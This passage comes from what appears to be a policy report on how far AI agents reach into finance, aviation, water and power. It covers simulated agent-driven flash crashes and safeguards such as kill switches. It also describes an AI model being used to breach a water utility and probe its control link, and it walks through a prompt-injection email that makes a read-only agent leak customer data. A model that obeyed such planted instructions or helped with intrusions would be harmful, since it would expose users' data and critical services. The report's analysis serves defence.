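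For *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) searched public software projects for configuration files in which developers list the servers an agent should connect to. They found 9,200 entries and matched 5,975 of them to known public servers. Some of the remaining third may be private servers, but others may be public servers that the matching missed, and the researchers have not yet measured its accuracy. An entry also shows only that somebody set up a connection, not that an agent used it.

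The dataset from Tounoussi and colleagues, exported in June 2026, contains 78,302 candidate servers. They tried connecting to some of these to find out what tools were offered, but could do so only where the connection needed no credentials or local setup. A server for patient records or grid controls should require credentials, so this method is weakest for the systems that matter most to this report.

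The totals also depend heavily on what counts as a server. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, from the same year, has just 2,297 verified repositories. None of these totals reliably measures how many connections agents have.

### Downloads, private connections and browsers

npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every package it successfully delivers, including deliveries to automated build servers, mirror sites and robots that download everything for analysis. A company's test system that reinstalls a server 50 times a day can add 50 downloads a day with no agent running, while a clerk who installs the same server once and uses it all year adds one. Stein's figures also exclude cached copies, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. He warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather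 than what companies routinely use.

Companies can also connect agents to their systems without publishing anything. *Measuring Agents in Production* draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with people who build agents, and its cases include insurance claims, human resources and customer care. Stein reports that 48% of the 69 people who answered the relevant survey question deployed agents for technology work, 44% for finance and banking, 42% for corporate services and 17% for legal compliance. The group is small and some gave more than one answer, but 44% for finance is far above the 5% of downloads that go to business and finance together, which suggests that downloads of public tools greatly understate office use.

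Finished products show the same pattern. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 deployed agents, 13 of which automate office work. Eight of those 13 use connectors to update records in customer-record systems. A firm that buys one of these products may never download a public MCP server.

Asking companies would not reveal everything either, because they may not know what their staff have installed. SC Media reports that Reco, a security vendor, found that 80% of the AI tools on its customers' systems ran without IT oversight, while 79% of all their online business software was authorised. Reco has a commercial interest in such findings, and its figure for AI tools includes browser extensions as well as MCP servers.

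Browser tools are the hardest to interpret because an agent with a browser and a user's login can reach any system the user can open in a web page. All five browser agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* work by clicking, typing and moving between pages, so they need no special connection to a bank or a hospital.

Usage data suggest that agents with browsers do more work outside computing and mathematics. In Stein's comparison of earlier studies, those fields account for 52% of use through Anthropic's programming interface but only 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. He expects tool counts to become less informative about particular sectors as general-purpose tools spread. Coding agents could also make the counts less useful. They helped create 62% of new public servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, and Stein's method will stop being useful if agents build their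 own tools when they need them.

### How near agents are to critical systems

The public data contain few tools made for critical sectors, and people rarely download them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, but it does not refute the Five Eyes agencies' view that agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure. An electricity company that connected an agent to its control room would have no reason to publish the connection on GitHub, so the public data would probably miss it.

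Agents probably get closer to critical systems through ordinary IT work than through tools made for sectors such as health care and power. Hospitals and power companies employ developers and administrators, who can use the most popular tools to let agents edit files, run commands and operate browsers. What such an agent can reach depends on the access it inherits from the account and machine it runs on. The same command-line tool could do far more harm on a network engineer's laptop than on a student's, but a census of published tools counts it once regardless of where it runs.

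For better evidence, the organisations that run critical systems would need to record which systems each agent's credentials open, whether the agent can change them or only read them, and what it does there. Part of this would be fairly easy to collect. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found that 85% of the 1,723 MCP applications they examined keep their server settings in files, which an organisation could search for. The search would have to be thorough, though. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for unsanctioned agents on company computers that reads only the files in a user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer has set up inside a single project.

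Stein compares ways a government could get such information. Public tools give the earliest warning. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a calendar connection and eight months before OpenAI did. Mandatory surveys of regulated companies could cover private, high-stakes uses, but they are expensive and would arrive months or years later. AI companies hold precise records of how people use their models, although he thinks they probably do not monitor the highest-stakes uses.

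The UK AI Security Institute already works with the Bank of England on Stein's monitoring project. For finance, he proposes measuring what share of transactions agents carry out, and whether they cluster in particular markets or at particular times. He wants similar frameworks for other high-stakes sectors. In energy, the equivalent would be the share of control commands that come from agents, and counting published tools cannot measure that share.

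## Financial markets and payments

Finance has unusually many action tools for a field where mistakes are costly, and Stein used it as a test case for monitoring agents. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase was close to the roughly 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds. The counts are approximate because they rely on a model's labels, which human checkers agreed with 83% of the time.

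The Bank of England, the UK's central bank and a partner in this monitoring, could use such counts to decide which firms to interview or ask for usage data. For example, Stein's figures show a trend towards tools for paying in cryptocurrency, but not how much money agents move.

An agent can affect a market without a payment tool by supplying research that traders use or drafting orders for a person to submit. Some agents now place orders themselves. The safeguards are different in each case.

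### Research that traders use

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. For example, an investment fund might have an agent that reads the news and writes a morning note for its traders. The agent has information-only access and cannot open the trading system. A trader decides what to do with the note, and any order goes through the firm's usual limits. Those limits can stop an order that is too large, but they do not test whether the reason for it is true.

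False information can move prices even if its author has no access to a trading system. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered soon after the agency denied the report. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) also describes a case from 2000, when a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Both cases predate today's language models, so the selling came from people and simpler trading programs.

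Wang and Saxena gave these hoaxes to three recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares, received one news item with some recent prices, and had to buy, sell or hold. All three sold all their shares in every trial with the Emulex press release. With the Associated Press tweet, DeepSeek sold in 99% of trials and Gemini in 96%. Luna almost always held, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation.

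The researchers had replaced Obama's name in the tweet with "the President". When they put the name back, Gemini sold in only 28% of trials, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had probably learned about the incident in training, and that knowledge would not help it with a new hoax.

These models were placing orders rather than writing research, but an agent that writes research can also repeat a false report in a morning note to traders. A trader who reads the note might recognise the hoax or phone someone to check. A trader who believes it will often read it too late to act on a rumour that lasts ten minutes. The delay gives less protection against a false claim that nobody corrects for a week, especially if traders at 50 funds read notes written by the same model.

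### Orders that a person submits

The fund could also let its agent fill in an order, such as "sell 5,000 shares", and leave a trader to submit it. According to Breeden, consumers and merchants have mostly used agents in a similar way, with the agent recommending a purchase and a person carrying it out.

The trader can easily see that the agent has written 50,000 instead of 5,000, but will have more trouble seeing that it proposed the sale because of a fake press release, since the order shows only a company, a quantity and a price. If the trader approves the order, the broker and the exchange will apply the same checks they would apply to an order the trader wrote alone.

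Prices can also change before an agent's order is placed. Wang and Saxena found that *TradingAgents*, a popular open-source trading framework, took a median of more than four minutes to reach a decision, even in its fastest configuration. By the time a person approves the order, the price the agent relied on may no longer be available. A limit order, which goes through only at a stated price or better, protects the fund from selling far below the price the agent relied on.

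Approval also applies to one order at a time. If 1,000 customers of a broker receive the same suggestion to sell on the same morning, each sees one reasonable sale but not the other 999. The broker could notice the pattern only by comparing accounts.

### Orders and payments that the agent places itself

Robinhood, a US broker for ordinary investors, began letting customers connect their own agents in late May 2026. The agents can trade without anyone approving each transaction, The Information reported. By early July, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts. By September the number had passed 150,000, according to Wang and Saxena.

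Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) explains that Robinhood puts the agent in a separate account, where it can spend only what the customer deposits. The Paypers adds that customers get a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. If a customer deposits $2,000 and the agent can trade only shares bought with that money, the customer can lose all of it. The notification arrives after the trade, so it can help the customer prevent later mistakes but can't stop the trade it reports.

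Giving an agent a separate account with a deposit limit protects the market less than it protects the customer. A hundred thousand such accounts could together hold $200 million, and the deposit limits would not stop the agents from all selling the same share at once.

Brokers and exchanges add their own checks. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Union's RTS 6 regulation requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to keep a kill switch that can cancel all unexecuted orders. US exchanges also use Limit Up-Limit Down, a mechanism that normally keeps a large stock's price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. It pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15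 seconds.

Such rules protect a market only if firms implement them properly. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software, which sent a large number of unintended orders to the exchanges. No language model was involved. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it for breaking Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force at the time.

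Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to answer. Seven came with code, and none of those enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that don't connect to a broker, but the danger is that somebody connects one to a real account and assumes that the limits are there. In a Wolters Kluwer survey that Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures, which suggests that large firms have gaps too.

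Payments have another set of safeguards. Robinhood also lets agents shop with its credit card, and Finovate's *Robinhood Lets Agents Trade Stocks and Make Payments* (2026) lists spending limits and manual approvals among the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that the payment firms Stripe and Ramp offer virtual cards for agents, and that Visa and Mastercard have introduced services to process and secure agents' payments. A card company can refuse a purchase that exceeds a limit and can often reverse one that the customer disputes.

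It is less clear who pays when the customer authorised the agent but not the particular purchase. Breeden considers consent and liability bigger issues than the payment technology, especially when one instruction leads to many transactions. A customer who tells an agent to "refill my fridge" has arguably agreed to buy milk, but perhaps not £90 of cheese. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

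Cryptocurrency has the least protection. Stein notes that regulators oversee it less and that there are fewer ways to reverse a payment. If a person keeps cryptocurrency in their own wallet and gives an agent the key, no card company can block a payment, so the agent can send the entire balance unless the wallet's software sets a limit. According to Stein, criminals have already manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, including thefts of $47,000 and $100,000 according to headlines he cites. These sums are small for the financial system but could be disastrous for the owner, who may have nobody to ask for a refund.

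### When many agents make the same trade

A market can usually absorb one agent's mistake, because other traders will buy what it wrongly sells. But similar agents are more likely to make the same mistake, and if thousands do so at the same time, there may not be enough buyers.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set this out mathematically. They divide each agent's trading into a part that corrects a wrong price and a remainder, which might come from a habit of the model or a reaction to the news. Suppose there are N agents, the remainder has variance σ² for each of them, and the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the average remainder is then:

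(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero because the agents' independent variations average out, while the second term stays the same. A large group of agents is therefore much steadier than any single agent if there is no correlation between them, but with a correlation of 0.5, at least half of a single agent's variance remains.

Ross and colleagues measured this correlation by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They estimated that even an infinitely large group of such models would keep about half of a single model's variance. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and whether the same company had made both models made no significant difference. If that holds generally, buying models from several suppliers would help less than expected. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so they provide much weaker evidence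 than 21 independent observations.

Researchers ran a simulated market for a single asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest traded at random. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of language models rose. In another version, every model received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on a lower estimate, which makes this a harsher test than a misleading news story. Each condition had only three runs.

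Wang and Saxena tested whether similar reactions could cause a crash. In their simulated market, a stock worth $100 trades for one hour. "Value traders" buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is below $100. Up to 800 agents each hold 300 shares and decide every four minutes whether to trade. They buy or sell as often as the three models did in tests.

At minute ten, a fake headline claims that the SEC is investigating the company. In the earlier tests, Luna had sold in 77% of cases after this headline, and the other two models had sold every time, almost always the whole position. In the market, 100 DeepSeek agents cause a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, a crash happens in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more it happens every time, whichever model they use. The agents sell everything within about four minutes, faster than the value traders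 can buy. In one run with 400 agents, the price falls to about $91 and recovers within minutes, but investors whose agents sold near the bottom have lost money.

Nobody has to plant a headline for the agents to make things worse. The researchers also simulated an ordinary large sale and a crash similar in size to the one in 2010. They repeated each shock with different safeguards, and the table gives the average of the largest falls in price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

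| | Fake headline | Large ordinary sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| News needs a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause, modelled on Limit Up-Limit Down, did not start after the fake headline in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales took about four minutes to arrive, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the price never stayed at the edge of the band long enough to trigger the pause. The automatic freeze blocks agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for a model to respond. It also halts trading unnecessarily, about 0.6 times in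 a calm hour with the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with the Gemini ones.

The loss limit has to stop an agent from trading rather than make it sell. In tests of a stop-loss order, which sells automatically after a set loss, the first sales pushed other agents past their own limits. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

Real markets differ from these simulations in ways that affect how many agents it takes to cause a crash. Real agents don't all decide on the same schedule. When each simulated agent's cycle varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The simulated stock was also thinly traded, and it took about 1,500 agents to crash a market five times deeper. That is only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all of them would have to hold the same stock and use the same model.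 Real customers choose different models and shares, and probably give their agents different instructions. In simulations with five investor personalities, 200 DeepSeek agents rarely caused a crash, but 400 still did every time.

Another common doubt about such experiments is that language models may not behave like people. In year-long simulations with S&P 500 stocks, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that the models only partly follow the patterns that behavioural finance predicts for human traders. This difference matters less here, because this section is about language models that trade.

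### Agent bank runs and the regulators' response

A bank lends out much of the money that people deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. Depositors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to do so first, and even a sound bank can fail if enough of them do. In an "agent bank run", agents would make the withdrawals, as in the earlier example of 5,000 companies whose agents react to the same rumour. If those agents could move money without a treasurer's approval, the deposits might leave overnight, and news of the withdrawals could then lead agents that had waited to withdraw too.

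Deposit insurance reduces depositors' incentive to run, though companies often hold deposits above the insured limit. A bank can also cap or delay large transfers. But freezing withdrawals is riskier for a bank than pausing trading is for an exchange, because a freeze can confirm the fear that started the run.

No bank run caused by agents is on record, which fits Stein's view that such risks are still mostly theoretical. The simulations above concern share prices, not deposits. For agents to start a run on their own, many of them would need permission to move large deposits without asking for approval. There is better evidence for some of the conditions that could contribute to these risks. Agents already trade real money, and different models often respond to the same news in the same way. But agents have caused flash crashes only in simulations, and the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026)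 fairly describes such crashes as "mechanistically plausible".

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, listed greater use of AI in markets and in banks' core decisions among its concerns. A year later, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks could rise rapidly. The Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reported by Euronext, 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. This is consistent with Breeden's assessment if most of those firms use agents for research and office work.

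The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities in October 2025. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The same month, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about agents on brokerage platforms, including whether the agents would herd into the same trades.

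In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes how language model agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market while the central banks observe them. The plan is to compare the agents with simpler rule-based traders, find out what makes the agents act alike, and test ways to change their behaviour.

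Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the design would matter a great deal, because a switch that responds to the same signals as today's exchange pause could miss a fall that takes four minutes. Brokers who knew which orders came from agents could act earlier, because they could freeze those orders and let everyone else keep trading.

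## Transport control, energy and other physical infrastructure

Pumps, railway signals and power lines are harder for an agent to reach than money, which is mostly a set of records that an agent can change directly if it has the right credentials. The computers and controllers that run this equipment are known as operational technology, and several layers usually separate them from the office network where an agent would read email.

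### From the office network to the pump

A water company might use a pump to fill a storage tank. A sensor measures the water level. A small computer beside the pump starts it when the level falls below two metres and stops it at five. Operators watch the level on a control-room screen, where they can change those two settings. Another computer stores years of readings, which engineers use to plan maintenance. Billing and staff email run on the office network.

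Engineers often describe such systems with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from 0 (the equipment itself) to 5 (the company's business network). CISA, the US cyber security agency, and eight partner agencies from seven countries in all used it in their December 2025 guidance. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives typical uses of AI at each level, which would look like this in the water company:

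| Level | In the water company | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5: business networks | Email, billing, engineering documents | Language models and agents that help with business processes |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stored readings, maintenance planning | Models that predict when a pump will need repair |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens | Models that spot early signs of a fault and alert operators |
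| 1: local controllers | The computer that starts and stops the pump | Small predictive models that detect unusual readings |
| 0: field devices | The pump and the sensor | Source of data for training models |

Most automation at the lower levels does not use language models. The rule that starts the pump at two metres is a fixed program. A predictive model might estimate from vibration readings that the pump will probably fail within a month, but it only takes in numbers and returns a number. A language model agent could read that warning, look up the pump's manual, check whether the company has a spare part and write a work order. CISA places language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data copied from the levels below.

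Many installations also have safety systems that act regardless of what the controller or the operator has ordered. The water company might fit a switch near the top of the tank that cuts power to the pump before the tank overflows. On a railway, interlocking prevents a signaller from setting two conflicting routes. In a power grid, relays disconnect a line that carries too much current. These devices limit what even an agent with access to the control-room screen could do. But they mostly work by stopping things, so an agent that triggered them needlessly could still leave a town without water or power.

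### Where operators use language models

On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, launched an AI system called SMART in the airspace around Washington, D.C. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* explains that the system predicts where traffic will build up and recommends routes and departure times.

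SMART is for traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across the country. Controllers still keep individual planes apart themselves. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says that the machine "never makes a decision". Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes one of the three airports in the pilot, replies that the FAA is using his constituents as guinea pigs for an unproven system.

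A bad recommendation from SMART would be more likely to cause delays than a collision, because controllers would still separate the planes. But it could make their work harder if it sent too many flights into one area. The FAA is already short thousands of certified controllers, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion before using it, but they cannot recheck 200 data sources by hand. A manager would probably notice a nonsensical route but might well miss a plausible one based on a wrong wind forecast.

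FedScoop describes SMART as predictive AI, so it is poor evidence that language model agents direct air traffic. A trial over the ocean, in which the UK air traffic company NATS is working with Google, is also poor evidence of this. ATC Network's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* describes the trial's models, which forecast where planes will leave heat-trapping vapour trails so that flights can avoid those areas.

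The language model projects in air traffic management are mostly research:

- Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues (2024), in *ChatATC*, proposed language model agents for traffic management. One of the researchers works at the FAA. Aerospace America reports that another, Max Li, is developing a model to help managers write ground delay plans, which hold flights at their departure airports when, for example, a storm reduces capacity at the destination. His team is also working on a tool that invents disruptions for trainees to practise on.
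- SESAR 3 JU (2026), a European partnership for air traffic research, tested whether BERT, an older type of language model, could add tags to the notices that warn pilots about hazards such as closed runways.
- Berro, Stefani and Christensen (2026), in *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface (Version 1.0.0)*, built a prototype at the German Aerospace Center that lets a controller say in ordinary language how to resolve a future conflict between planes. The software uses a language model and a separate conflict-resolution tool to find the solution closest to that instruction. It runs only in a simulator.

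The German prototype comes closest to controlling air traffic, since a real controller might pass its answer straight to a pilot. The risk depends largely on how the work is divided between the language model and the conflict-resolution tool. If the tool offers only safe solutions, even a wrong choice by the model won't be dangerous.

Air traffic organisations have also considered language models for office work. *State of the Industry Report* (Ochin and Mangortey, 2025) reviews how these organisations apply them to safety management and safety data analysis. Mistakes in this work would take longer to affect a flight, but a model that overlooked a pattern of near misses could leave a hazard in place for months.

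CISA describes types of use in power, water, rail and road traffic without naming operators. One of its few specific examples is a model built into equipment to predict changes in a power grid's frequency, which is again a forecasting task. The Five Eyes agencies' later statement about agents in critical infrastructure doesn't show whether agents control physical equipment, because it would cover an agent that answers questions about holiday leave at a power company as well as one that opens circuit breakers. Stein's counts of energy and drone tools have the same limitation.

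### CISA's advice on safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. Safety here means physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release or a burst pipe. A language model can also hallucinate a plausible but false answer, and an operator who believes it may run the plant in an unsafe state.

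They give other reasons for caution with AI near equipment:

- Some equipment has to respond within strict time limits that an AI system may not meet.
- Investigators may be unable to find out why a model made a particular decision, which also makes it harder to certify as safe.
- A model can become less accurate when the plant changes after its training.
- False alarms distract operators, who may then make mistakes of their own.

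The advice clearly rules out letting a language model decide when to shut down a pump that adds chlorine to drinking water. It is less clear about a model that tells the operator a high chlorine reading probably comes from a faulty sensor, because the operator still makes the decision but may base it on what the model wrote. CISA accepts AI recommendations that support operators' decisions, and it wants staff trained to check them against other evidence, such as a second instrument. Under the AI Now Institute's stricter rule, no agent that reads untrusted data could make such recommendations.

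Which of them is right depends largely on whether operators keep checking. CISA also warns that people who rely heavily on AI may miss safety problems that the AI misses, and may forget how to run the equipment by hand.

CISA recommends that operators push data out of the control network rather than let an AI system in to retrieve it. The water company's control network would send a copy of its readings to the office every few minutes, and the agent would read the copy. With a one-way link, the agent cannot send a command back, even if an attacker has hijacked it. Where AI influences control directly, CISA wants people involved in the decisions and a way to fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

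Even with a one-way link, an agent's mistake can affect the plant if a person acts on it. If the agent misreads the data and reports that pump 4 is in good condition, a technician may skip it. The copied data may also be worth stealing. CISA advises operators to prioritize protecting network diagrams, equipment inventories and descriptions of safety logic, because they remain useful to attackers for years. An agent could leak those documents without changing anything at the plant, and someone else could use them to plan an attack.

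The guidance is voluntary, and operators may not always know when it applies. Equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, and some of these AI features need an internet connection. A utility that replaces a broken controller could therefore bring AI into the lower layers of its control system without anyone deciding to. CISA suggests contracts that require suppliers to disclose such features and to let operators switch them off.

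### The flight-notice outage of January 2023

People and older software have already caused the kind of data failure that an agent might cause. In the early hours of 11 January 2023, the FAA system that sends safety notices to flight crews failed. The agency ordered airlines to pause all domestic departures while it checked that its flight and safety information was correct.

After a preliminary review, the FAA (2023) said that contract staff had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronize the main database and its backup, and that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. Departures stopped for 90 minutes, according to the NBAA (2026), a business aviation association. More than 10,500 flights were late that day, according to FlightAware figures in the Washington Examiner's *FAA blames contractor for recent outage that affected thousands of flights* (2023).

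The contractors caused the delays by deleting files, without touching a radar, a radio or a plane's controls. An agent doing their job with the same permissions could have done the same. If an agent only needed to look up notices, a database account without permission to delete anything would have prevented it from deleting the files.

We can learn little about false notices from the outage, because the damaged file stopped the system, which made the problem obvious. The FAA grounded flights until it could trust the data again. An agent that drafted notices could publish one that listed the wrong runway as closed. The system would keep running, and pilots might act on the notice before anybody found the error.

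The FAA has since replaced part of this system. General Aviation News' *First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul Completed* (2026) reports that the agency moved thousands of users to a new service in April 2026 and shut down one of the two old systems, with the other due to follow later in the year. Other faults can still stop flights. On the day SMART launched, a circuit failed at an air traffic facility in Philadelphia, and the FAA had to pause flights across the Northeast. It found that a construction crew had cut the backup line. Showing that agents make air travel less reliable would require comparing how often they cause failures with how often contractors and construction crews already do.

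### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

The January outage began with a mistake by people who had access to the database. On 28 August 2023, a correctly prepared flight plan stopped the UK's automatic flight-plan processing, although nobody outside NATS had changed anything on its computers. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority appointed, explains how it happened:

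1. The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted it to a standard format and added extra waypoints, the named points that define a route.
2. NATS's software looked for the part of the route in UK airspace. It found where the plane would enter and then searched for where it would leave.
3. The software correctly rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the original plan. It then tried Deauville in France, which has the code DVL.
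4. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the plane would leave UK airspace long before it entered.
5. Since this was impossible, the software disconnected itself so that it would not send corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did exactly the same thing.

The sequence took about 20 seconds. NATS staff could then enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data, but it would soon have gone out of date as planes changed speed or route. NATS had its staff keep the data on airborne flights accurate, and it restricted departures for about seven hours.

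More than 700,000 people were affected, many of them for several days. The panel estimated the total cost at £75–100 million. It found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure.

The panel also found that NATS's design document had required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer left out the necessary logic, and neither company's tests caught the omission. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this failure, which required a particular combination of duplicate names, a missing exit point and waypoints that Eurocontrol had added.

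An airline's agent could submit such a plan without any access to NATS's systems. Checking the agent's work would not help, because such a plan complies with the international rules. The weakness is in the receiving system and exists whoever writes the plan. NATS responded by filtering out plans that could cause the same error. Agents might make rare combinations more frequent if they filed many more plans and revised them more often, but the incident gives no evidence that they would.

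The backup failed because it ran the same software on the same kind of hardware as the primary system. NATS and the manufacturer intended it mainly to protect against broken equipment. An operator who uses a second copy of a language model to check the first has a similar problem, since both copies may misread the same document. Ross and colleagues found similar responses among trading models. If this also happens in other work, even a different model may offer less protection than expected.

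The damage in both aviation failures was large partly because the responses were cautious. The FAA stopped departures when it could not trust its notices, and NATS's software shut down rather than pass on a route that made no sense. Both responses depended on detecting a fault. If NATS's software had calculated a wrong but believable exit point, it might have passed the error to controllers.

### An AI-assisted attack on a water utility

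In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. Gambit Security recovered the evidence and asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to examine it.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a serious compromise of a water utility's office network. Claude also identified a system that connected the utility's offices to its industrial equipment and tried to get into it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the industrial control systems. It does not report any disruption to the water supply. The attack was part of a campaign that stole large amounts of government data and civilian records from Mexican government organisations.

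Dragos was most concerned about how Claude came to look at the control side at all. The attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it, but Claude recognised the connecting system as important within hours of gaining access to the office network. An attacker without help might have taken much longer to notice that system, or never noticed it.

Dragos also argues against exaggerating the case. It found no new techniques against industrial equipment, and says that in real investigations it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The models mainly helped the attacker use known methods faster. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice that utilities need more monitoring deserves some caution. Commercial interest is less likely to explain its finding that AI gave the attacker no new control-system capability.

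The attack at Monterrey failed, but it might have succeeded if the login on the connecting system had been weaker, so it offers other utilities little reassurance. A utility's own office agent starts on the side of the boundary that the attacker had to break in to reach. If the company gives the agent a login to the connecting system so that it can read tank levels, someone who hijacks the agent does not have to guess a password. That person could then operate the pumps if the login allows it.

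### How much harm needs access to the controls

The two aviation failures show that bad or missing data can stop a national service and cost tens of millions of pounds, but not that it can crash a plane by itself. A false entry could cause a crash only if it got past the software's checks, a controller or pilot acted on it, and later safeguards, such as the collision-warning equipment on airliners, also failed.

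The balance of risks is different in water and power. An agent that could change settings directly might damage equipment before anyone had time to read an alarm, leaving safety devices as the main protection. An agent without that access would first have to mislead someone who had it. CISA considers this possible, and lists unsafe operation and damaged equipment among the results of giving decision-makers false information. It would take less to interrupt service, because an operator who can't trust the readings may have to shut a plant down, much as the FAA stopped departures. The effects would also be more serious than those of a late flight, since hospitals depend on power.

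It seems likely that an agent with only data access could cause expensive disruption, while the worst physical damage would usually require access to controls or an operator who believed false information. The weakest part of this estimate is how often operators would believe such information. Researchers could measure this in simulators by giving traffic managers or plant operators a series of AI recommendations, some based on false but plausible data, and counting how often they accept those. The SMART pilot could provide real-world figures if the FAA published how often managers overrule the system and what happens when they don't.

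Utilities could also test the limits on an agent's access by logging in with its credentials and recording every system that opens. After an incident, investigators would need to know whether an agent supplied or changed the data. If an agent uses a contractor's account and deletes the wrong files, the logs will show only that the contractor deleted them. CISA recommends that operators log an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines.

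## What an attacker can do through an agent that may only read

The office agent's three tools are meant only for reading, but a stranger could still use them to steal the customer list. The agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out through its web requests, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta".

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, in which researchers had found such leaks since April 2023. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the leaks, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

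### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the office agent to look up the company's customers and then open a page on the stranger's website, with the customers' names at the end of the address. When the manager asks the agent about supplier debts, its mail search returns the email. The agent follows the instructions, and the stranger reads the names in the website's log.

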